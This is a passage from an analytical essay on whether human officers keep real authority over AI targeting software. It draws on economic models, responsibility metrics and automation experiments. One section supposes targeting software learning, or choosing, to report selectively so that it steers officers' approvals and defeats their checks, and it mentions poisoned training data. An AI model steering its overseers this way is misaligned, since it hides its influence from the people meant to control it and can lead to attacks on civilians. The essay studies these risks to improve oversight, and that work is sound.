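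The experiment covered management decisions, and Park left out models that an organization runs and aligns itself, which an armed force might well use. It still gives a reason to doubt that rewording a request is the same as getting a second opinion.

### Using up the time for review

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study comparing how West Point cadets and the American public trust AI, describes the reported use of the Maven Smart System in the US-Israeli war against Iran. US Central Command reportedly used the software to get information to senior commanders for decision in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

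Speed of this kind could give a commander more time to think. If the file on a target arrives at nine in the morning instead of five in the afternoon, the commander has eight more hours to examine it. That time is lost if the headquarters attacks at once or uses it to process more targets. A reviewer has the same right to refuse however many flags arrive, but the time to consider each one falls from four minutes at 135 flags per nine-hour shift to 27 seconds at 135 flags an hour.

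Spending more time on each target is a military disadvantage because the same number of operators will process fewer targets, as Wolf (2025) points out in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. The law of war requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify a target, and in Wolf's reading they may weigh this disadvantage against the civilians whom a longer check would save. A commander can therefore lawfully decide that some checks take too long, and may do so long before any particular target appears.

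Hurried reviewers tend to look for a quick check. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that operators of Lavender, a system said to rate residents of Gaza as possible militants, checked only whether a person was male before accepting the name. The facts are in dispute, and Wolf uses the report only as an illustration. Such a check would catch every woman the software had wrongly flagged but none of the wrongly flagged men.

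Time pressure, whether from a deadline or a queue, weakens human review when people habitually let unexamined proposals pass. Requiring consent gives some protection against a deadline, but an officer whose superiors expect an empty queue by evening can approve 135 proposals without reading much of them. More reviewers, fewer proposals or a rule that unexamined proposals lapse would help, but none of these extends the time available before an incoming missile hits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, lists time among the things a reviewer needs, along with adequate information, competence and a practical ability to refuse.

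### How often the adviser decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this problem mathematically for companies. They called nominal authority "formal" and effective authority "real".

Their model has a boss, the "principal", and a subordinate, the "agent". They may carry out one of several projects, which all look alike at first. Some of the projects are bad enough that neither person would pick one blindly. By making an effort, the boss learns what every project is worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. There are then three possibilities:

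- The boss is informed and picks the project that the boss likes best.
- Only the subordinate is informed and recommends a favourite, which the boss approves because it is probably better than nothing.
- Neither is informed, and nothing happens.

The boss's expected payoff is

$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$.

Here $B$ is the value to the boss of the boss's own favourite project, and $g_P(E)$ is the cost of becoming informed. The fraction of $B$ that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite is $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate effectively decides, which have probability $(1-E)e$.

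Suppose the boss is an approving officer and the subordinate is targeting software, with $e = 0.9$. If the officer is informed 90 percent of the time, the software effectively decides with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If the officer is informed only 20 percent of the time, that probability rises to $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, even though the officer's formal authority is the same.

This doesn't mean that 72 percent of the attacks are mistakes. In the simplest version of the model, $\alpha$ is the probability that both parties would prefer the same project. If $\alpha$ is 0.95, the software's choice replaces a different choice that an informed officer would have made in only $0.72 \times 0.05$, or 3.6 percent, of cases. Software can have a great deal of effective authority without anybody noticing, because the officer would usually have agreed anyway.

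Nor does $E$ stay the same when the software improves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss's best amount of checking satisfies

$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$.

The left side is what the boss gains by being informed, and it shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or shares more of the boss's aims. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to people working with AI and found the same pattern. The human makes less effort as the AI gets better, and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

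With a simple quadratic cost of checking, like the one in their worked example, the officer's chance of being informed is $E = 1 - \alpha e$ when suitably scaled. If $\alpha$ is 0.95, improving the software from $e = 0.5$ to $e = 0.9$ cuts that chance from 0.525 to 0.145 and raises the software's share of the decisions from 24 to 77 percent. The officer is responding sensibly to better software, not being lazy or biased. Results improve from about 75 to 88 percent of the best possible value, before counting the cost of checking. The officer can therefore lose effective authority while decisions get better, and people who care only about outcomes may not mind.

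The right to approve still has some effect. Athey and colleagues found that people put in at least as much effort when they make the final decision as when the AI does, because what they learn is more likely to affect the decision.

Organizations can respond to better software as the officer does. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems*, an article from a research centre at West Point, describes a belief that decision-support software will outperform people at more and more tasks as it improves, which implies that targeting will need less human judgement. A headquarters that accepts this belief might cut the number of analysts, which would lower $E$ further.

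Overload and urgency both weaken a boss's checks on subordinates. In Aghion and Tirole's model, having more subordinates makes each one harder to check, and a short deadline allows only a cursory investigation. They mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then usually have to approve it.

The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project always does the boss at least some good, so blind approval beats doing nothing. This assumption fits weapons badly, because destroying an ambulance is far worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole recognize in a footnote that their result changes if some projects would harm the boss. An uninformed boss can then refuse to approve any project until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harmful ones.

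An officer could do the same by refusing to approve any attack unless the images are clear enough to show that the target is not an ambulance. This works only with information the officer can verify, which economists call hard information. A clear video may qualify, but the officer has to take a score of 0.93 on trust.

### How far selective reporting can shape belief

An officer who sees every object and has plenty of time may still be misled by how the software describes each one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a critique of how people discuss military AI, warns that framing effects in decision-support software may undermine careful judgement. For example, software could describe the same lorry as a "probable launcher" or as a "vehicle, 40 percent chance of being civilian". An economic model of persuasion shows that software can influence even people who calculate perfectly and are unaffected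 by wording.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report all the results truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

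Suppose 30 of 100 vehicles are hostile, and an officer approves an attack when the chance that the vehicle is hostile is at least 0.5. The officer approves no attacks without a report and 30 with a complete and accurate one. A designer who wants more attacks can choose a test that reports "hostile" for all 30 hostile vehicles and for 30 of the 70 civilian ones. Such a test might detect only a hot engine and a long cargo bed. A "hostile" report is then right exactly half the time, so the officer approves 60 attacks.

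| Report | Officer's standard | Hostile vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | 0.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Selective | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Selective | 0.9 | 30 | About 3 |

Every report in the table truthfully gives the test result. With the selective reports at the 0.5 standard, the officer makes the right decision for 70 of the 100 vehicles, the same number as if the officer had refused every attack. The selective reports double the number of attacks compared with a complete report, but the officer's decisions are no more accurate than with no report at all.

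The officer's standard limits how far this can go. Someone who reasons correctly must hold beliefs that average out to the original 30 percent, because evidence that raises suspicion of some vehicles has to lower it for others. Let $q$ be the share of vehicles that the officer approves for attack and $t$ the standard. Each approved vehicle has at least a probability $t$ of being hostile, so $qt$ cannot exceed 0.3, and

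$q \le 0.3/t$.

Raising the standard from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the maximum approval rate from 60 to 33 percent. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one, and finds that persuasion becomes less effective. This finding depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how much the judge minds.

The standard can also fall. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection may drift downwards as states use probabilistic outputs in place of legal assessment. If the standard in the example fell from 0.9 to 0.5, selective reports could lead to attacks on as many as 30 civilian vehicles, up from 3.

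Selective reporting works this well only if the officer lacks other evidence. A "hostile" report exactly meets the 0.5 standard, so a small piece of contrary evidence is enough to change the officer's answer. The model also assumes that the officer and the designer start from the same 30 percent, that the officer knows how the test works, and that the officer approves when the standard is exactly met. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much under their rules as under any other form of communication with a rational receiver, so the 60 percent is an upper limit.

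This limit disappears if the officer misjudges how reliable the test is. Someone who believes that every "hostile" label is 95 percent reliable will approve whatever carries the label, even if the software puts it on all 100 vehicles. Automation bias can therefore make people easier to persuade than the model allows. Kamenica (2019), a review of later work, covers only decision-makers who understand how their information is produced, and many operators probably don't.

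Applying either economic model to weapons extends it beyond its original subject, since Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms and other organizations, and Kamenica and Gentzkow about courts, lobbying and advertising. Park draws on both to discuss AI advice to managers, and concludes that a system which proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, considers using the persuasion model for persuasive AI but expects that listing all possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. "Launcher or lorry" is an unusually easy case. It is much harder to define the states and agree on their probabilities when a man on a roof with a radio could be directing fire or calling his brother. The models explain how a human can approve a decision without controlling it, but their percentages are not estimates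 for any real weapon.

### Honest error and steering

Targeting software can have effective authority over an officer's decision even without any intent to influence it, just as a broken thermometer can determine which patients a clinic treats for fever. This can happen through honest error, in which the software's mistakes do not depend on what the officer will do with them. It can also happen through steering, in which a person or system selects what the officer sees because of the decision it is likely to produce.

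Honest errors at many points can lead to a wrongful attack that no one intended. Wolf traces these errors from the first legal judgement, about which classes of people or objects an army may attack, to the final identification. Lawyers may misjudge a class of objects, or engineers may choose features that civilians share with fighters. The classifier may malfunction, or the system that locates a target may find the wrong person.

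Software can steer a decision without having aims of its own. A vendor might tune its product to produce more strikes because its customer counts strikes. An enemy might corrupt the training data, a risk Blanchard and Bruun call data poisoning. They also note that some harms may come from deliberate design choices rather than faults. Software trained to maximize the share of its proposals that officers accept could learn through trial and error to report selectively, even if its developers didn't intend it. An AI system that had acquired aims of its own and understood how officers respond could report selectively on purpose.

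Vendor values are harder to classify. Park found that alignment changed which groups a model favoured when it ranked competing interests, so an organization that buys the model takes on priorities it did not choose. Those priorities influence the organization's decisions even if the vendor sincerely wants a safe product. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the organization delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor controls.

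Suppose a check reliably clears half of all the civilian vehicles it examines. If the software reported the 30 civilian vehicles as hostile by mistake, the check cuts wrongful approvals from 30 to 15. But a system that is steering the officer's decisions and has information about the check can report 60 civilian vehicles as hostile. The check then clears 30 of them, and the officer again approves 60 attacks, half of them on civilian vehicles.

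Steering may also change what the officer learns about the evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's benefits from withholding information that would make checking easier. They also suggest that such a subordinate might submit a proposal late to leave less time for review, though a wary boss could treat the delay as a warning sign.

Tests on known cases are good at catching unintended errors, because a classifier that confuses tractors with launchers in a trial will probably do so in the field. They are less reliable at detecting steering of the officers' decisions, which may appear only when approvals have consequences. A change in the reports after officers quietly become stricter is one possible sign of steering. A fixed classifier would keep sending the same mixture of good and bad cases, so if the reports soon begin to clear the new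 standard by a narrow margin, something is adjusting them to the officers' answers.

### Have human staffs not always done this?

Commanders have never reviewed all the information themselves. Analysts discard photographs, intelligence officers decide which reports reach the commander, and planners who favour one course of action can present it between two hopeless ones. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Human staffs also make terrible mistakes. During the Kosovo war, Wolf recounts, the attackers struck the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because they mistook it for another building.

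This objection is right that staffs have long filtered information for commanders, and that filtering doesn't by itself take away a commander's authority. But commanders have ways of controlling a staff that may be missing when software does the filtering.

Aghion and Tirole list recruitment, training, career paths and rules as ways a boss can bring subordinates' aims closer to the boss's own. For example, a colonel who keeps hiding bad news can lose a promotion. Engineers can retrain software, and an army that owns its software may find it easier to correct than a colonel, but an army that rents a model from a vendor may not be able to change the values built into it.

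A staff can also object without being asked. A sergeant who used to buy milk near the target may point out that the building is a dairy. Software will flag this only if it has the relevant data and somebody designed it to raise such objections. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, holds that approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect evidence and objections, ask for further checks and has real power to override a recommendation.

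Human mistakes are also more varied than those of a single program. A second staff that searched independently and found 90 percent of hostile objects would probably find nine of the ten that the filter missed, but a second copy of the same software, working from the same data, would find none. Analysts share training and prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent, but a single program installed in every headquarters makes the same mistakes in all of them.

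A human staff is also slow, which limits how many proposals reach the commander in a day. Replacing the staff with faster software removes that limit but does not increase the commander's capacity to review proposals.

Software has some advantages as a filter. It can keep a record of every object it rejected, with the score, while an analyst may not remember glancing at a photograph and throwing it away. An engineer can also rerun the software overnight at a different threshold. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that well-designed decision support, properly used, may help reduce civilian harm, but insists that the duty to comply with the law rests with the people using it. A commander with good software, a few sceptical analysts and time to listen to them could have more effective authority than a predecessor who relied on a tired staff and a paper map.

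## How much of the outcome does the human still determine?

Comparing the effective authority of a commander who has good software with that of one who has a tired staff requires a way to measure it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring the share of the outcome that comes from the human rather than the machine. The model is built on the four stages of automation, and its worked example is a weapon that finds, classifies and engages targets with a human involved.

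### Entropy and the human share

The model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has probability $p$, learning that it happened conveys $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. A coin landing heads conveys one bit, two heads in a row convey two bits, and an event that was certain conveys none. Entropy is the average over everything that could happen. For an outcome with two possibilities, such as attack or no attack, it is

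$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

This is highest, at one bit, when $p$ is 0.5, and it falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

Other information can reduce the uncertainty. It is hard to guess whether a stranger is carrying an umbrella, but much easier after a look out of the window. The uncertainty that remains, on average, is the conditional entropy. Douer and Meyer divide it by the total:

$\mathrm{Resp}(Z)=\dfrac{H(Z\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_m,Y_a,Y_s)}{H(Z)}$.

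$Z$ is the action carried out, $Y_1$ to $Y_m$ are the measurements that the automation acquires, $Y_a$ is its analysis, and $Y_s$ is the action it selects. The human share is 0 if these outputs completely determine $Z$ and 1 if they provide no information about it. For a weapon whose software makes a single recommendation $Y$, the formula simplifies to $H(Z\mid Y)/H(Z)$.

Suppose the software recommends an attack in 30 percent of cases, and the officer never attacks without a recommendation. If the officer approves 95 percent of recommendations, attacks occur in 28.5 percent of cases, and the total entropy of the outcome is 0.862 bits. Once the software's output is known, uncertainty remains only in cases where it recommends an attack. The officer's 95–5 split leaves 0.286 bits in those cases, so the average over all cases is $0.3 \times 0.286 = 0.086$ bits. The human share is $0.086/0.862$,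 or about 0.10. An officer who approves 70 percent of recommendations has a share of $0.264/0.741$, or about 0.36.

These figures depend on counting the 70 percent of cases in which the software recommended nothing. If an army recorded only recommendations, the software's output would be "attack" in every recorded case, so knowing the output would remove no uncertainty about the outcome, and the share would be 1 for both officers. An auditor who used only the approval log would conclude that the human decides everything, because the log omits every object that the software ruled out.

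Douer and Meyer's weapon case has a similar omission. They assume that the automation detects every object and that the only difficulty is classifying it, so their figures exclude objects that the sensors miss. For detected objects, the human share depends mostly on whether the operator or the software is better at telling targets from other objects. They measure this ability as sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds of object. A perfectly rational operator's share is below 20 percent when the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, 40 to 60 percent when the two are equally good, and 60 to 80 percent when they are equally poor, because a poor aid is hardly worth consulting.

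The model also doesn't account for time. A weapon that fires only with the operator's consent and one that fires unless the operator vetoes the attack can receive the same score, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between them is sometimes smaller than people think. That may be true when the operator has plenty of time, but not when the operator has only three seconds to respond.

### Calculated, measured and perceived shares

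Real operators may not behave like a rational operator who knows exactly how accurate the software is. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the human's calculated share in determining the outcome with what people did and what they believed they had done.

Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each saw a rectangle and judged whether it came from a batch of longer, defective items or shorter, intact ones. The lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. The experimenters increased the overlap for some students to make them less accurate. An aid also classified each item, and a red or green square showed the result. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student did 100 rounds with an accurate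 aid, which caught 87 percent of defective items and wrongly flagged 13 percent of intact ones. Each also did 100 rounds with a poorer aid, which caught 69 percent of defective items and wrongly flagged 31 percent of intact ones. The first 50 rounds with each aid were practice.

In a second experiment, 30 other students, all of the less accurate kind, used two aids with the same high sensitivity but different thresholds. One was the accurate aid from before. The other had such a low threshold that it flagged 99.6 percent of defects and 65 percent of intact items.

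| Experiment | Student | Aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | More accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Less accurate | Accurate, very low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

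Across these six group averages, the calculated and measured shares correlated at 0.98, and the measured shares and self-ratings at 0.94. The model therefore predicts well which arrangement leaves people more influence, but it is much worse at predicting how much, as the gaps of 34 and 31 points in the second and fifth rows show. In both cases, less accurate students overrated themselves and interfered with an aid that was better than they were. Their extra influence made the results worse, since they would have scored higher by ignoring the rectangle and following the coloured square.

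The second experiment bears directly on thresholds in targeting software. Changing only the aid's threshold, with its sensitivity fixed, roughly doubled the human share. The students stopped trusting red squares because about half of them were wrong, which they learned because they saw on the screen after every round whether they had been correct. An officer who approves strikes may wait weeks for such feedback, or never get it, and so may keep trusting a threshold much more than they should.

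Observers tend to misjudge the human's share of responsibility. In Douer and Meyer's (2022) *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, one student in each of 30 pairs did the task while the other watched, and the observers took too little account of the aid's quality. The same bias appeared in a real workplace. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* applies the model to a fault in a dairy factory, where the automation was so much better than the operator that the best policy was always to follow it. The operator's calculated share was zero, yet managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. A board of inquiry after a wrongful attack consists entirely of observers, so it may make the same error.

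### What the share leaves out

The formula assigns to the human whatever the automation's outputs fail to predict. This remainder includes good judgement, but also whims, fatigue and slips of the finger. Suppose that among 1,000 objects the software recommends attacking 300, and 30 of those recommendations are wrong. Four officers review them:

| Officer | Recommendations refused | Human share | Wrong recommendations refused |
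|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 30 at random | 30 | 0.17 | About 3 |
| Refuses exactly the 30 wrong ones | 30 | 0.17 | 30 |
| Tosses a coin | About 150 | 0.49 | About 15 |

The officer who tosses a coin has by far the highest share. If that officer also tossed a coin for the 700 objects the software did not recommend, the share would be 1.

An excellent officer can score close to zero because the formula counts only the human's unique contribution. If an expert studies every object independently and reaches the same conclusion as a very good system in 297 of the 300 cases, the expert's share is about 0.03. A bored officer who approves everything but presses the wrong key three times gets the same share, although only the expert would have made nearly the same decisions with the software switched off.

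An older measure, counterfactual pivotality, has the opposite fault. It sets a person's responsibility at $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of other things that would have to change before the person's act made a difference to the outcome. At level 5 no attack happens without approval, so $N$ is 0 and the approving officer scores 1 every time, even if they read nothing before approving. Pivotality describes nominal authority well, while the ResQu share comes closer to describing effective authority, although it also reflects noise.

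An average over many cases also cannot show who determined one particular attack. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two scores for single events, one for the human's part in the analysis and one for how reasonable the chosen action was. In its example, a system raises an alert. The chance of a real signal is 72 percent based on the alert alone, 1 percent based on the human's own observation alone, and about 8 percent based on both. The final belief is much further from the system's (a distance of 0.58) than from the human's (0.16), so the human contributed 79 percent of the analysis. The human ignored the alert. The alert turned out to be correct, but ignoring it was still fully reasonable because, at 8 percent, doing so had the better expected result.

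The analysis score is useful for the early stages. An officer who knows only what the software displays has to believe whatever that information supports, so the officer's share of the analysis is zero regardless of who presses the button.

None of these numbers measures moral responsibility, and Douer and Meyer say they mean only causal responsibility. An officer who approves a strike without reading the file may have a causal share near zero and still be badly at fault. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual philosophical account, which holds that a responsible person must have contributed to the outcome and understood the situation well enough.

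People's sense of responsibility is a poor guide to how much choice they have lost. Faas and colleagues had 274 people watch videos of a delivery drone in trouble and pick one of six actions within seven seconds. Software left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out any others. People with only one action available felt less responsible for a crash than the rest, but those with two did not differ significantly from those with six. An officer shown two proposals may likewise feel fully in charge after software has discarded four others. Participants in the study could still see the greyed-out actions, but an officer would not see proposals that a filter had removed.

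### Override rates, planted errors and altered outputs

The simplest alternative is the override rate, the percentage of recommendations that people refuse. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a reason for suspicion, but other values are hard to interpret. Two of the four officers in the table each refuse 10 percent of recommendations, but one catches ten times as many mistakes as the other. In the drone experiment, people with one action left rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions. That doesn't show they were careless, because rejecting the action could not save the drone.

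Override rates are especially misleading about the early stages, since nobody can override a recommendation that the software never made. Filtering may even lower the rate. If the software wrongly flags a milk lorry as a target and hides the context that would have revealed the error, the officer approves the attack and the override rate drops. Headquarters could easily mistake that drop for a better classifier.

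Inserting known mistakes and counting how many a reviewer catches gives a clearer picture of the reviewer. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes empirical tests of this general kind, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period, as an alternative to checklists. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, and an override log would have recorded these misses only as approvals. Some participants ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

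The result depends on which errors the tester plants. An officer can easily catch a lorry mislabelled as a launcher in a clear photograph, but may be unable to if the same lorry is under a tarpaulin at night. Planting only a few errors also makes the estimate imprecise. If an officer catches 16 of 20, the measured detection rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

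Testers can also plant an error before the information reaches the reviewing officers, for example by deleting a real launcher from the display. If every officer misses it, they are not at fault, and the test has shown that they have no other way to get the information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes three factors in catching errors: how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work.

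The most direct way to test how much software influences a person's decision is to change its output while keeping the facts the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar experiment from 2019, in which Green and Chen gave people criminal case files with or without a computer's risk score and asked for a pretrial decision. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

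For targeting, two randomly chosen groups of officers could review the same recordings, one with the label "probable launcher" on the screen and the other without it. If the label raised approvals from 60 to 90 percent for real launchers and from 5 to 35 percent for civilian lorries, it would have changed the decision in at least 30 percent of reviews of each kind. A good label should change minds, but a wrong one can lead officers to approve attacks on civilian lorries, so the test needs cases where the label is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

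This test also distinguishes the expert from the bored officer, both of whom had a share of 0.03. If the tester reverses the recommendation in 20 cases, the expert mostly keeps the original answers, while the bored officer approves the reversed recommendations.

Testers can alter one stage at a time. They might switch from highlighting to filtering, change a label, reorder the list or replace one of the proposed actions. The approval button stays the same, so a consistent difference in which attacks officers approve measures how much the altered stage influences their decisions. These tests have to use recordings or simulations, because putting false labels on a live strike would be irresponsible. This is a real weakness, since officers who know that a strike isn't real may check the target less carefully, or more carefully if a supervisor is assessing them. *Human oversight of agentic systems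 in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight already consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI in real settings.

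## What do experiments show about errors at early and late stages?

The advice to automate information heavily and decisions lightly is based on the assumption that people catch more of a computer's mistakes when it informs them than when it recommends an action. Researchers have tested this assumption since 1990, mostly on students doing simulated military tasks. In a typical experiment, participants do the same task with aids that automate different stages and are occasionally wrong, and the researchers compare how good the decisions are.

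Experiments support the assumption fairly well for wrong recommendations. They provide much less evidence about what people do when software hides something from them, because most left the underlying data on the screen.

### Status or recommendation

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had 32 people identify aircraft in a simulated air defence task. An imperfect aid gave participants either facts about an aircraft's status or a recommendation about its identity. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reports that the aid's errors did more harm when it gave recommendations. Someone who receives only the facts has to work out the identity and may notice that something doesn't fit.

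Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo classify the recommended identity as decision automation, although in targeting it would normally count as assessment. The experiment is usually cited to support automating the early stages, but it is also a reason for caution about software that labels aircraft "hostile".

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a more realistic test. Participants saw a battlefield map with enemy units in red and friendly units in other colours. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. The software gave one of four kinds of help:

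| Aid | What the software showed |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them |
| Low decision automation | All possible pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The best three pairings |
| High decision automation | The best pairing |

When the software was right, every aid made decisions more accurate. Recommendations helped more than information did, and the narrower the recommendation, the more it helped. Correct recommendations also made decisions much faster. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

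Wrong recommendations did more damage when the software was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time, because people relied more on the better aid. As a hypothetical example, suppose people follow 70 percent of the better aid's wrong recommendations and 30 percent of the poorer aid's. In 100 engagements, the better aid makes 20 wrong recommendations and people follow 14. The poorer aid makes 40 and people follow 12, so slightly fewer errors get through even though the software makes twice as many.

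The result for low decision automation is the most relevant to targeting. Participants could see all the information and choose any pairing on the aid's list, but a list in the wrong order misled them much as a single wrong recommendation did. In this experiment, errors in a prioritized list, which many people would call "information", did the kind of harm that the stage model predicts for automated decisions.

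The information aid also had an easier test than real targeting software would. It recommended nothing, so participants had no wrong recommendation to follow. It listed the possible pairings, so participants did not have to notice that one was missing. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute its good result partly to the fact that such aids do not hide the "raw data". A filter that removes data would lack this advantage, even though it works at an earlier stage than a recommendation.

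### Redirecting a missile in flight

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested recommendations for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile then in development that the US Navy wanted to be able to redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. If an enemy air defence launcher suddenly started transmitting, a controller would have to decide quickly which missile to send.

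The participants were 64 engineering students who had trained for about 90 minutes and passed a quiz. They worked from a printed table with missiles in the rows and targets in the columns. An empty cell meant the missile could not be redirected to that target, and a number in brackets gave the time left to decide. Each student solved one problem with the plain table and another with small circles beside the candidate missiles. Darker circles marked the missiles the computer rated higher. For half the students, the problem with circles came with intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

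Students decided faster with the circles, whether or not the recommendation was right. The circles did not significantly affect overall accuracy, but students who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those who received a right one. Cummings and Guerlain interpret this as a sign of automation bias but acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. The extra intelligence may instead have made the problem harder.

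Their paper also describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice forming in flight. Pilots with an aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that only present information, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Cummings and Guerlain removed the recommendations from their next prototype. The computer would still find the candidate missiles, at level 7, and the controller would choose among them without advice, at level 1. This division is reasonable for facts such as fuel and warhead type, since nobody could check 128 missiles by hand in the time available. But the controller then sees only the missiles that pass the computer's filter, and if the software wrongly leaves a cell empty, the table still looks complete. The experiment varied the recommendations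 but not the filter, so it could not show how often people would notice that the best missile was missing.

### Pooling 18 experiments

These experiments are small and their results vary, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. Within each experiment, they ranked the aids by degree of automation, placing an aid higher if it automated more of the same stage, covered a later stage, or both. They also ranked the results, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

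The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the result always rises as automation increases, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

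More automation therefore tends to help while it works and to leave people worse off when it stops. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. These tendencies are averages over very mixed results. More automation lowered situation awareness in five experiments, raised it in two and had no effect on it in four.

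The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared aids on either side of the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, so they can take over more easily.

The figure of −0.90 is widely used to support a boundary between analysis and decision, but it appears to rest on only two experiments. The other four in the group of six do not seem to have measured manual performance after a breakdown. The correlations in the two that did were about −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had worked on both. The boundary may still be real, since the experiments on wrong recommendations point the same way, but two experiments cannot establish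 it as firmly as the number suggests.

A breakdown also differs from a wrong answer, because users know they have to take over when a program stops working, but a program that labels a tractor as a launcher appears to be working normally. The correlation of −0.34 reflects how well people manage without the software, which matters if an enemy jams it, but not how well they notice its mistakes.

None of the 18 experiments compared heavy automation of an early stage with light automation of a later one. An army might have to choose between a system that does nearly all the sensing and analysis but leaves the choice to an officer, and one that does little analysis but suggests an action. The meta-analysis could not rank these two because nobody knows how much analysis is equivalent to one suggestion. Its results are a reason for caution about adding decision automation, but they do not show that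 information automation is safe at every level.

An experiment at the University of Western Australia found that automation had drawbacks even at the early stages. Tatasciore and colleagues (2019) had students track nearby vessels from a simulated submarine. An aid that gathered and analysed information moderately improved performance, but it reduced situation awareness and made students worse at tasks that were not automated. An aid that recommended decisions improved performance further and reduced workload, and it reduced situation awareness no more than the information aid did. Students also coped when this aid gave wrong advice.

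### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and trained crews doing complicated work might behave differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) examined this with professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with software that provided one of three degrees of automation, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close.

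Crews with more automation handled the faulty valve no worse than crews with less, and they scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

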